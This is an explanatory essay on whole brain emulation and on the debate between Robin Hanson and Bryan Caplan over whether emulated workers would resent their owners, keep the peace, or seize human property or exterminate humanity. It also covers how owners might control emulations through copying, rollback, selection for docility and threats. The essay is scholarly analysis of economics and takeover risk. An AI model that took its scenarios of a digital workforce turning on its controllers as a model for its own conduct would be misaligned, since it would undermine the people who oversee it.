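# How emulated human minds might regard and bargain with their biological owners

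## What an emulated mind is and who its owner might be

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would record the structure of the person's brain in fine detail and use the record to build and run a computer model that thinks, remembers and acts much as the person does. The model is called an emulation, and the biological person whose brain was scanned is its original. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what such copies would mean for wages, law and property. Some have also asked whether copies at work would resent their owners, and what the copies could do about it. Much of that debate took place on economists' blogs in 2016 and 2017. All the evidence in it is indirect, because nobody has yet emulated a human being.

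Suppose a firm scans an accountant's brain on a Monday. On Tuesday the copy wakes in a simulated office with a set of accounts to finish. It remembers Monday's breakfast, the house, a husband and two children, and as far as it can remember, it has just come in to work. Whether it has a home to return to that evening depends on how the firm scanned the accountant and who controls the computer.

### Scan, model, run

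Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave the standard account of the method in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which they drew up after a workshop at Oxford University. A scan records the brain's neurons (its signalling cells) and the synapses that connect them. The modelling stage turns this record into a database of parts, with a rule for how each part changes when its neighbours act on it. A computer then runs the model by applying these rules repeatedly, while a simulated body and surroundings supply sights and sounds.

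Nobody needs to understand how the whole brain produces a thought. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the job to porting a program, which programmers can move to a new machine without knowing how it works, as long as they know its language. He argued that engineers who understand only the small parts of a brain cannot redesign the large ones, so emulations would keep roughly the motives and abilities of the people they came from. The accountant's copy would still be attached to her house and children, because nobody would know which synapses to leave out.

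A simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour by any means that work, while an emulation also reproduces its internal workings. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal version, a system has a state *x(t)* at each moment. A rule *f* combines that state with the inputs *I* to give the next state, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and another rule turns the state into behaviour, *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A model with its own internal rule *F* simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it yields the same behaviour within a tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By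 that standard, the accountant's copy need only think something she might have thought on Tuesday, not exactly what she would have thought.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Similarly, a chatbot trained on the accountant's emails might complain of missing her children because her emails contain such sentences, but that would not be evidence of how an emulation would feel. The phrase "digital twin" can cause similar confusion. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford plans to train an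 AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. That would model human brains in general and contain no one's memories.

### Which scans leave an original alive

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three routes from brain to computer. In the destructive route, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the result into a model. In the gradual route, tiny devices enter the living brain, and each learns to imitate a single neuron, replaces it and moves on to another, until no biological neurons remain. The nondestructive route would use imaging fine enough to capture individual synapses from outside the brain, though Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. It is the only route that leaves the original alive beside the copy.

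After a nondestructive scan, the accountant goes on living alongside her copy. After a destructive scan, only the copy remains. Her family may mourn her or believe she has survived, depending on whether they think the copy is the same person, a question on which philosophers disagree. After gradual replacement, she continues in a new material, and there is no second accountant.

Chalmers uses an example to show how people would probably treat the original and the copy after a nondestructive scan. Dave was scanned yesterday, and today there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers writes that it is natural to hold that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave has some rights but no claim to these.

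An emulation may have rivals even if the scan destroyed the original brain. Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who considers an offer to copy her again. For simplicity, he assumes that she would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings while the new copy started from scratch. A person whose brain was destroyed in scanning could therefore exist as several emulations, only one of which has the old life. All the emulations descended from one original form a clan, and its members may be very unequal.

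If the technology grows out of present methods, the destructive route will come first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe synapse mapping as inherently destructive. Researchers chemically fix dead tissue, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image them one by one. They have done this for the whole brain of the adult fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons. *ApproxBrain* (2026) calls the fly's wiring diagrams effectively complete, but adds that such diagrams do not show which neurons suffice for a given computation. The largest human sample mapped at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and in the original release proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Computing power is well ahead of brain mapping. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale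 of a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. However, they drew the individual connections at random from probabilities based on MRI scans and held the synapses fixed, so the model has nobody's memories and cannot form any. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) expects no fully functional, autonomous whole-brain model within ten years, while Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* considers a first human brain on a computer likely within a few decades. No one has emulated a human brain, and even mouse brain emulation is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

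### Copying, pausing, restoring and speeding up

Once a mind is software, whoever controls the hardware can do things to it that no employer can do to a human being.

An emulation's controller can copy it. Hanson supposed that the hardware would let an operator cheaply read out an emulation's current state and write it into another machine. The two minds would be identical at first and diverge as their experiences differed. A human worker needs some twenty years of upbringing and training, but a copy can start work at once, so the main limits on the number of copies become the price of hardware and the law. A firm with a tax deadline could turn one accountant into forty, all of whom would remember the same husband. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg raised two questions that the law does not answer: what would become of marriages and contracts when one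 party is copied, and whether copies would start out with equal shares of the original's property.

The controller can also pause an emulation by stopping the computation and keeping the stored state. The copy would not notice the pause. If the firm paused the accountant's copy and resumed it three years later, the copy would expect the children to be the same age as when it was paused.

An operator who has saved a state can restore it. Sandberg describes an emulation that risks its life, dies, and is restored from a backup without the memories it has formed since. He regards this as a partial death, and perhaps not a very bad one. An emulation that controls its own backups comes close to immortality, but an owner who controls them can use them to manage staff. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that owns an emulation called Emma. The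 company finds that she does bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting again after a pleasant holiday, so it keeps rolling her back to productive states like that one. Emma is a composite of thousands of brain scans and has no earlier life to miss. The accountant's copy does have an earlier life, and if a firm restored it every night, it would start each day believing it was still the first Tuesday.

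Finally, an emulation could run faster than a brain. The speed-up is the ratio of the time an emulation experiences to the time that passes for biological humans. Hanson worked through a case with a ratio of about 260, assuming that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second to run at ordinary human speed and that engineers can build computers out of molecular machinery. At that ratio, the accountant's copy would have 2,080 hours during her husband's eight-hour day at the office, enough to do a year's work at forty hours a week. Existing simulations run slower than a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a model of 86 billion neurons, far cruder than an emulation, that ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time.

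### Whom a copy might resent

An emulation's owner is whoever controls whether and how it runs. This could be the accountant herself, if she paid for a copy to take on extra clients and keeps the fees. It could also be her employer, or an investor who financed the scan in return for the copy's earnings. Hanson also considers copies that borrow the price of their own hardware and repay it from their wages. Such a copy might own itself but still owe a creditor. He adds that the owner could be a thief, since pirates who stole a single copy might make millions of illicit copies and torture them into working as slaves.

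The accountant's copy could resent her, the owner or biological humans in general, for different reasons. It would probably feel jealous of the accountant, meaning that it would resent her for having what it regards as its own. (Philosophers often use "envy" for wanting what another person has without thinking it already one's own.) She has the house and the husband, and the copy remembers them as its house and its husband, though she may have done nothing wrong. The copy is more likely to feel a grievance towards the owner, a belief that the owner has wronged it, since the owner set its hours, kept its pay and can switch it off. Resentment of biological humans as a class would be about property. They would own nearly all the land, buildings and shares when the first emulation woke, and a copy that started from scratch would own nothing. That difference would matter more if, as Hanson forecasts,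 emulations went on to do most of the world's work.

A decent owner could fix some complaints about hours and pay, but no owner could give back a marriage, and only a change in the law could alter who holds the land. The owner and the original, both possible targets of the copy's resentment, can also be the same person. If the accountant commissioned her own copy, she is both the woman at home with the children and the person who can switch it off. If her employer commissioned it and the scan destroyed her brain, the copy has no living original to be jealous of, though it may still grieve for the life it remembers.

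### What it would feel, what it could claim, what it could get

People who argue about emulations often confuse what a copy would feel, what it could justly claim and what it could obtain. The first is a matter for psychology, and the second for ethics and law. The third depends on the copy's bargaining position, which is how much it can gain in a negotiation given each side's outside option. A party's outside option is what it would have if no agreement were reached.

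Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would feel anything. Some hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and others that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans to the latter view and argues for it by imagining a person's neurons being replaced one by one with perfect substitutes, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, either it vanished with a single neuron, which is hard to believe, or it faded while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. In the second case, someone who seemed to be functioning normally would be badly mistaken about their own experience. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most probably stays. His argument assumes that a computer can duplicate exactly what each neuron does, which nobody has shown. Whether emulations feel matters less for bargaining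 than for justice, because an emulation faithful to its original will act as though it feels, as Hanson pointed out, and it can stop work whether or not it is conscious. Sandberg, in the Live Science interview, advises assuming that emulated people do feel, since the opposite mistake would be worse.

Even if emulations are conscious, a copy's feelings, its claims and its bargaining power may not match. A copy that the firm restores every night might be cheerful and still have a claim to pay for years of work it cannot remember. Another might be intensely jealous over the original's husband but have no claim on him, since he married the original and never agreed to a second wife. A third might have an excellent case for wages but no way to press it, because if it stopped working, the owner could pause it and start a fresh copy from Monday's scan. A copy with no case at all might still get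 what it wants if it is the firm's accountant and has the payroll passwords.

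## Hanson's view that emulations would mostly keep the peace

Robin Hanson expects emulations to do nearly all the world's work for pay that barely covers the cost of their computers, while biological humans live on their investments. He thinks the emulations would probably leave the humans' property alone, at least for a while. He first made both forecasts together in a 1994 essay, where he called the copies "uploads", and returned to them in a chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), and a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). In the book, he assumes that emulations are cheap and that the law does little to limit copying, and uses standard economics to work out what follows.

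Hanson is modest about his analysis. In a passage that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review*, Hanson expects it to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent without that condition.

### How pay falls to running cost

Hanson's example is again the contract lawyer. Suppose that 1,000 human contract lawyers earn 50,000 a year each, that an emulated lawyer costs 1,000 a year to run, including hardware rent, power and cooling, and that clients spend the same 50 million a year on contracts whatever the price. The first emulation earns close to 50,000, far more than it costs to run, so an investor will finance another copy. Each new copy slightly lowers what a lawyer can charge, but adding copies remains profitable as long as an emulation earns more than it costs to run.

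| Lawyers at work | Pay per lawyer | Left after an emulation's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 49,000 |
| 2,000 | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 25,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Human lawyers leave the trade long before the last row, since nobody can feed a family on 2,000. Copying stops at about 50,000 lawyers, when each earns a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker going. Clients still spend their 50 million, but all of it now passes through the emulations to the owners of the hardware, the power stations and the land. Until wages fall that far, the money in the last column goes to the emulation if it owns itself and has no debts. Otherwise much of it goes to a lender or an owner.

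Most lawyers might refuse to let anyone copy them on such terms, but their refusal would not keep wages up. Hanson argued in 1994 that wages would fall even if only a few lawyers were willing, provided there were too many of them to conspire to keep their pay high. A willing lawyer agrees to a new copy if she thinks its life would be worth living even after it had repaid the loan for its hardware. Pay then falls towards the lowest figure that any capable, willing lawyer will accept, and copies of that lawyer come to make up a large share of all contract lawyers. A rival who holds out for 20,000 has almost no bargaining power, because the client can hire another copy of somebody cheaper.

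Few people today would choose to work for subsistence pay, but Hanson expects copying to quickly change who does the work. The people with the most copies would be capable workers "who value life even when life is hard", and investors would speed this up by seeking out such people and lending to them first. Attitudes to death would shift in the same way. Some people would see deleting a short-lived copy as no worse than drinking too much and forgetting a party, and Hanson expects their copies to outnumber those of people who dread deletion.

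Wages would collapse in some trades before others. Hanson allowed that early emulations without good bodies would displace programmers sooner than janitors, and that in some trades nobody with the right training would have been scanned. Copies entering those trades could borrow money to pay for training. In the book he gives a rough estimate that almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people to compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. With the illustrative numbers, that is 4,000 a year or less.

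Hanson denies that such poverty need be miserable. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a critical review for Econlib (2016), Hanson points out that a poor emulation need not suffer hunger, pain or grime. It could also have excellent entertainment in its free time, although he expects working days of perhaps twelve hours. He argues that poverty would not carry the low status it does in a rich society, because most emulations would be poor. That seems right if emulations compare themselves with one another, but it is less convincing if they compare themselves with humans, who would do little work and own much of the hardware.

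### Who gets rich

In 1994, Hanson wrote that most humans would grow richer from their investments, even if they stopped working, provided that they held roughly the same mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and that a large enough part of the emulations' wages went to repay those loans. Someone whose only asset was a salary would lose nearly everything, so Hanson advised his readers to spread their savings across mutual funds and property, and to look for ways to sell fractions of their future wages.

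How rich the owners become depends heavily on growth. In the book, Hanson assumes that the emulation economy doubles every month. At that rate, savings of 1,000 held in shares that merely kept pace with the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, to 4 million. Caplan calls this the craziest claim in the book and would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. Without such a boom, wages could still fall to the cost of running an emulation, but people with small savings could not count on a comfortable retirement.

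Caplan, who otherwise finds the scenario pleasant for humans, compares them to shareholders, outnumbered by the workforce but "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Hanson is less sure that humans would be in charge. When a reader assumed that humans would control emulations from the start, Hanson replied in a comment under Caplan's review, asking how much control stockholders have over public companies today.

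### Volunteers with something to lose

A very large, fast and poor workforce would therefore make money for a few slow, rich owners. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that productive emulations would keep most of the ordinary human mind, because breaks, wandering thoughts, office politics and even love help people work well. If he is right, the peace would have to come from the emulations' circumstances and interests, not from docility.

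The peace would begin with how emulations came to exist. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson describes the first emulations as high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, who undergo destructive scans in a world that forbids slavery. They do not expect to become slaves, and their society tries to make sure that they do not. The argument rests mostly on the ban and the volunteers' success, but the destructive scan helps. An accountant who could stay at home and send a copy to the office might agree to terms for the copy that she would never accept for herself. If the scan will destroy her brain, she is bargaining over what she probably regards as her own future, and she can refuse and keep her well-paid job.

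That outside option disappears once the scan is complete. Hanson also expects scans of the most promising young children to follow soon after, and a child cannot volunteer in the sense that a successful surgeon can. He admits that attitudes to slavery might also change. He writes that if the law came to permit slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation with useful skills could fill a whole slave sector. After surveying the economics of slavery, he concludes that it would not suit most jobs. In the book he adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the example of the lawyers, an owner who took everything above running cost would collect 49,000 a year from the first emulation and nothing from the fifty-thousandth.

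### Why workers would leave the owners' property alone

In 1994 Hanson considered what would happen if emulations refused to repay their loans and seized the humans' capital by force. He compared this to children refusing to repay their student loans or fund Social Security, the American state pension, and to short people rising up one night to kill everyone tall. He wrote that most societies contain groups that could take over if they coordinated, yet they rarely try. Short people have close friends who are tall, and they know that if they killed the tall, the blond might be next, and nobody could tell where the killing would end.

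Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, and that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled. So he advised humans to let emulations live and work among them, and to lend to and trade with emulations through the same institutions humans use with each other. He thought that banishing emulations to space or the sea might be a mistake, and that taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property might be "especially unwise". On this view, peace depends a good deal on how humans behave, and an owner who can copy, pause and delete a worker at will is already acting against Hanson's advice.

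By 2016 Hanson mainly compared ordinary humans to retirees. Caplan quotes him as writing that "a reasonable hope is that ordinary humans become the retirees of this new world". Hanson argues that working people could take retirees' houses and savings by force but don't, partly because they have many direct ties to retirees and partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order that everyone relies on. If a court cancelled one group's title to its land, for example, every other owner would have reason to worry.

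Hanson concedes that workers today expect to retire one day, whereas emulations do not expect to become human. But he thinks emulations would have retirees of their own, because an emulated mind would become inflexible after a few centuries of experience and lose its job to younger competitors, but could retire cheaply by running slowly. In Alexander's example in Slate Star Codex, if a year at full speed costs $100, an emulation with $10 in savings can run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year, and a bond paying 1 per cent will cover the cost indefinitely. It would experience about a week every twenty years. It would also be slow, defenceless and dependent on somebody honouring the bond, which is roughly the position of a biological human. A working emulation that hoped to retire this way would have a reason to oppose a general seizure of savings.

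Hanson thinks people underrate motives of this kind. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes giving a talk to about seventy retired people, many of whom believed that only empathy stops the rest of society from killing them and taking their belongings. He replied that there are economic reasons for respecting property too. A reader objected that robots could easily recognise humans, because the difference between them is clearer than any division in present societies. This is a good objection to the argument about short people, since anyone planning to rob the tall has to worry about who will be robbed next, while emulations could agree to rob biological humans and nobody else. The shared bonds and courts still give emulations a reason to hesitate, as long as they cannot easily separate their own claims from human ones.

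Social ties look weaker than financial ones in Hanson's scenario. In the 2014 chapter, he expects the emulations' cities to be toxic to ordinary humans, who would live elsewhere. In the book, a typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so an hour-long lunch with a human would take about six weeks of its time. An emulation could slow down for the meal, but its colleagues would have lived through those six weeks without it. Distance and the difference in speed would create something close to the separation that Hanson associated with violence in 1994. The first emulations would remember human husbands and children, but copies of copies, after centuries of experience, seem less likely to feel much for humans.

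### How much Hanson promises

Hanson argues that emulations "may be reluctant" to take humans' property if both groups rely on the same or closely connected systems of law, finance and politics, and if many social ties survive. When Caplan criticized this argument as too weak to reassure anyone, Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had read more reassurance into it than he had offered. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He also said he had not ruled out emulations being slaves, but had claimed only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be.

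The hope also covers only a short time, since Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last a year or two by the human calendar and says he can tell readers little about what might happen to humans after that. But emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 2,000 years in two calendar years, and Caplan objected that even a small risk of expropriation in each generation would add up over so many generations.

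Although Hanson expects emulations to mostly keep the peace, he does not think human survival is what matters most. In answers that Caplan published on Econlib (2016), Hanson rated how good he thought different futures would be. He gave 5 to a future in which civilisation reaches the emulation stage, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year after that. Caplan was appalled that human extinction made so little difference to his scores.

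### Hughes's charge and Hanson's answer

The bioethicist James Hughes found the 1994 scenario frightening and thought Hanson was too pleased with it. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he called it a "dismal, elitist utopia", in which an enormous population of emulations would work for the price of electricity and disk space while a few of the most successful ruled over them. Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and replied on a World Transhumanist Association mailing list. In his first message, he complained that Hughes had painted him as gleefully advocating a "ruthless pampered ruling class" (Hanson's paraphrase of Hughes). The two later published their messages with closing remarks.

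Hanson answered that he had forecast low wages without celebrating them, and that he had not predicted a ruling elite. He said his scenario was consistent with either high or low concentration of wealth, and that if he took a side between humans and emulations, it was with the emulations, who were poorer. This is mostly a fair account of the essay, although Hanson had written that strong hierarchies might develop among emulations, with some of them like "gods" beside the rest. Hughes eventually accepted that Hanson had meant to write a forecast, but still doubted that the essay was neutral. That doubt has some basis, because Hanson had argued that nearly everyone could come out ahead.

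They also disagreed about what to do with the gains. Hanson had written in the essay that politicians under pressure would do better to tax emulations and their copies than to ban them, and should give the money to those who would otherwise lose out. He added in a footnote that, counting each copy separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. Hughes read the proposal as a grudging concession to unrest. He wanted to redistribute money from rich to poor, whether human or emulated, and favoured a guaranteed basic income. He also wanted limits on copying, a fifty-hour cap on the working week, and a rule reserving at least 30 per cent of an emulation's processing for its own unpaid pursuits.

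Hanson said that he was open to redistribution but could not tell whom Hughes meant by the poor. If a clan has a million copies, each earning an illustrative 1,000 a year, its members are the poorest people in the world when counted individually, but the clan as a whole has an income of a billion. A human with 20,000 a year has twenty times a copy's income but may be closer to destitution, because food and housing cost so much more than computing. Hanson also wanted to count the emulations that a limit on copying would prevent from existing, since he thinks it is good to create a life worth living. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, and that he could favour a roughly equal society without settling all of these questions. He agreed that the clan was a serious problem for democracy, and wondered about a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

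Hanson doubted that any law could raise emulations' pay very far. He imagined hardware that costs $1 a year per emulation, a minimum wage of $100 a year, and an emulation called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him a million dollars a year. Running 10,000 hidden copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the expense of hiding the computers. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every machine that could run an emulation efficiently, and would have to do so in every country. Hanson guessed that regulation could not raise pay above about ten times its unregulated level, perhaps $10 a year instead of $1. Hughes agreed that enforcement would take global governance, but thought cheaper surveillance would make it easier.

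Either man's policy could affect the peace. Taxing subsistence workers to pay people with investments would give emulations a new grievance, and Hanson himself had warned against taxing them too heavily. Hughes's limits on hours would remove one cause of complaint, but his limits on copying would stop emulations from having the copies that many of them might want. Hughes worried most that selection for low pay would eliminate the emulations who might want unions or minimum wage laws and leave only the hard workers. Hanson replied that nobody could prevent such selection without severely limiting the number of copies made of each person. He presumed that the copies in John Smith's hidden workforce would not complain.

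## Caplan's view that emulations would be chosen for obedience

Hanson relies heavily on selection, expecting investors to make the most copies of people who will accept low pay, long hours and deletion. In a June 2016 review, his colleague Bryan Caplan argued that this selection would go further. He pointed out that Hanson reasons about emulations by analogy with people in general, yet also says that only a tiny, hand-picked group would supply the copies. Caplan argued that investors free to pick anyone would surely prefer "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. He calls such people "robot-like". If most emulations were copies of them, hardly any would resent their owners.

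Hanson pressed Caplan for his reasons. He read up on the economics of slavery and reported on Overcoming Bias that he could find no basis for Caplan's claim that "all ems would be fully slaves with no human personality". The blogger Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought Hanson had done this reading too hastily. In a post that July, Caplan replied to Hanson that he could not remember writing any such sentence. He said that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Unlike Hanson's wording, this allows for many self-employed emulations. Hanson had some excuse for his wording, though, because earlier that summer Caplan had summed up his scenario as "Humans own ems, ems own nothing."

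### The five steps

The July post sets out the argument in five steps, beginning with sympathy. Caplan thinks most people would not regard an emulation as human, so it would not count as human under their laws either. He reasons that empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, and that people feel only a mild version of it for other animals.

The second step is that humans would control which brains were copied and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Humans unrestrained by conscience or law would choose whatever suited them best, which could include slavery.

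Caplan next argues that, morals and law aside, a self-interested owner's only reason not to treat workers as slaves is not knowing how much each can do. In an earlier reply to Hanson, Caplan (2016) explained that an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile has to kill nine-tenths of the workforce, including many who were doing their best. Owners in the past therefore often mixed punishment with rewards such as cash and better treatment.

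The fourth step in Caplan's argument is that copying would let an owner find out how much an emulation can do. An owner could make a few dozen copies of the accountant, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and record what they achieved. Since the copies all start as the same person, the best performance shows roughly what the others could do. The owner could then hold every later copy to that standard and threaten it with terrible pain if it fell short. A hundred copies of one accountant might be able to meet a quota that would be impossible for most of a hundred different accountants.

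Caplan sees little reason for humans to loosen their control later, because treating all emulations a little better costs more as their number grows. He also sees little danger of organised revolt, because humans would have bred the workers for docility, a lasting disposition to obey without complaint, as farmers have bred their animals. Strictly speaking, owners would be selecting emulations rather than breeding them. An owner would pick one suitable person and copy that person a million times, which is much faster than changing a herd over many generations. But this limits the owner to personalities that already exist among humans, at least until engineers learn to alter emulations.

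### How well the steps hold together

In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend resources on torturing and scaring them, which is why slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". He regards emulation as a quicker way to get docile slaves. His argument is stronger without threats of pain, because a worker who is content to serve already tries hard, while one who works only from fear has a grievance and a motive to revolt. Matt Cederholm, a reader of the July post, suggested copying people who enjoy servitude. If such a person had the right skills, the copies would work well and have no wish to rebel.

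In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson disputed the first step of the argument by returning to his volunteers. He argued that people who submit to a destructive scan must see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or else somebody is killing them against their will. This is a fair point about the volunteers, but Caplan's claim is about most people. A volunteer might be sure of surviving as an emulation while voters and judges thought the volunteer was dead and the emulation was a machine. Expecting good treatment would help only if the volunteer had secured it beforehand, in terms a court would enforce.

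Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's July post, doubted that owners would know their workers so well. Tests on a few dozen copies would be a good guide only if the work stayed fairly uniform for long stretches of the emulations' time. A human owner who checked on an ordinary emulation once a day would see it about once every three or four years of its life, which McCluskey compared to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Emulated managers could watch more closely, but he expected them to sympathize with their emulated staff, much as human managers do with theirs. His objection applies more strongly to jobs that change, such as running a company, than to a copy that its owner restores every evening to do the same accounts again.

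Hanson also looked for evidence on docility, and reported on Overcoming Bias that he had found no data on docility in slaves, but that psychologists group it with other passive traits. In the standard five-factor model of personality, these traits go mainly with neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and distress), and to some extent with agreeableness and a lack of openness. Neurotic people are less productive in most jobs, so owners who selected for docility might end up with anxious and mediocre workers. These are averages over many people, however, and an owner who can copy workers needs to find only one who is both docile and productive.

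### Two forecasts that do not conflict

Caplan makes two forecasts in his review, each of which depends on a different condition. He warns that emulations would rob humans "with fire and blood," but he also writes that they would pose no serious threat. He added two postscripts to explain the apparent contradiction.

The warning applies if emulations are as human as Hanson assumes, and it depends on the risk of expropriation that accumulates over generations. In a ten-point summary of his opinions, Caplan added that the risk would probably rise with time. Within a few generations, the emulations would have a separate identity and their own social network. They would vastly outnumber the humans, who would hold most of the wealth but no longer contribute anything to the economy. He thought conflict between the two groups could plausibly become genocidal.

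If humans select emulations for docility, humans stay in charge of politics and business, and nobody takes their property. Caplan believes humans would select for docility, so he hopes the age of emulations comes, although he considers its arrival "astronomically unlikely".

Both forecasts can be true because they assume different conditions. Caplan uses the warning to force a choice on Hanson, who can either keep his human-like workers and give up much of his hope for peace, or keep the peace and give up most of what he writes about the emulations' friendships, love affairs and religion. The two forecasts would clash only if an emulation could be as human as Hanson supposes and as docile as Caplan supposes. Caplan therefore has to think of docile workers as less than ordinary people. His "large majority" also leaves a minority of emulations that are not docile, and he does not explain what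 they would do.

Hanson took the danger seriously. After he and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson had admitted a 30 per cent chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant to say "at most" 30 per cent and was not sure what he had actually said. Even as an upper limit, a risk that high would leave humans' retirement insecure.

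Caplan's moral verdict depends on his separate belief that emulations would not be conscious. He calls a world of enslaved emulations "a great outcome" because humans would be rich and safe, and the emulations would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". The verdict would not hold if emulations were conscious, and Caplan concedes in his ten-point summary that conscious emulations would have hard and perhaps hellish lives even in Hanson's gentler scenario. His only argument against their being conscious in that summary is to ask why mere simulations would be.

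Caplan's forecast does not depend on whether emulations are conscious, since a faithful copy would act as though it felt fear either way. Jan Mikkelsen, another reader of the July post, thought it reasonable to regard as conscious any emulation on which torture works. That is a reason to reject Caplan's verdict, but it does not change his predictions about wealth, control and revolt. Public belief does matter to the forecast, because the law would be less likely to protect emulations if most people shared Caplan's opinion, even if it were false.

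### The test on five random pages

In another post that June, Caplan (2016) wrote that Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people get emulated. He thought that if owners would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the details in *The Age of Em* were wrong. Hanson did not think docility mattered much for most of the book, and challenged him on Twitter to check five pages at random. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew only from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and used a random number generator to select pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336.

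On page 241, Hanson discusses how clans would supply workers to large labour markets. Caplan replied that robot-like emulations would have no reason to form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. On page 304, Hanson suggests that emulations, who never fall physically ill, might plead temporary mental illness to avoid things they did not want to do. Caplan replied that robot-like emulations would not be inclined to make excuses. But he accepted some passages, such as Hanson's claim that productive firms could quickly displace others by copying whole teams.

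Page 336 happened to contain the comparison of humans to retirees that Caplan had attacked in his review. He repeated his objection, but found the passage "basically right" if emulations were robot-like. He ended by lowering his estimate of Hanson to "only 80% wrong", though he admitted he did not quite know how to score the exercise.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reviewed the same verdicts and got a lower figure. Caplan had commented on 23 passages. Hanson set aside four: one where Caplan disputed a word's meaning, one that Caplan said he could not judge, and two that Hanson thought Caplan had misread. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected twelve, which made Hanson 63 per cent wrong by Caplan's standards. Six of the twelve rejections rested on the assumption that emulations would be robot-like. Hanson calculated that without that assumption, Caplan would have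 found him only 31 per cent wrong.

The 31 per cent figure counts all six disputed passages as correct. Leaving them out would give six errors in 13, or 46 per cent. Hanson traced two more rejections to Caplan's belief that emulations would remain slaves and own nothing, so Caplan's picture of the workforce accounts for eight of the twelve. The other four concern computer security, innovation and the size of cities.

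These percentages measure how often Caplan agreed with Hanson on a small sample of passages that Caplan chose from the five pages, not whether Hanson's forecasts are true. They do give a rough idea of how much the forecasts depend on the workers' character. Caplan's assumptions about the workforce overturned eight of the 19 passages, far less than 90 per cent but more than one would expect if docility hardly mattered. The overturned passages include much of what Hanson wrote on those pages about how emulations would see themselves and organise, the subjects that matter most for whether they would share a grievance and act on it.

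### Whether a person without complaints is still that person

Hanson found the robot-like worker hard to believe in. As he understood Caplan's answers, such workers would mind nothing except disappointing their masters, would never disagree with each other and would organise only when ordered to. Hanson said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like this, and asked Caplan to name any who were. Such workers might not be productive, and people like this might not exist at all, in which case selection could not supply copies of them.

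On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued from history that workers can become much more submissive and still be recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries today accept more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers and farmers would have tolerated. People still understand past workers by analogy with themselves, and Hanson thinks they could understand somewhat more submissive emulations the same way.

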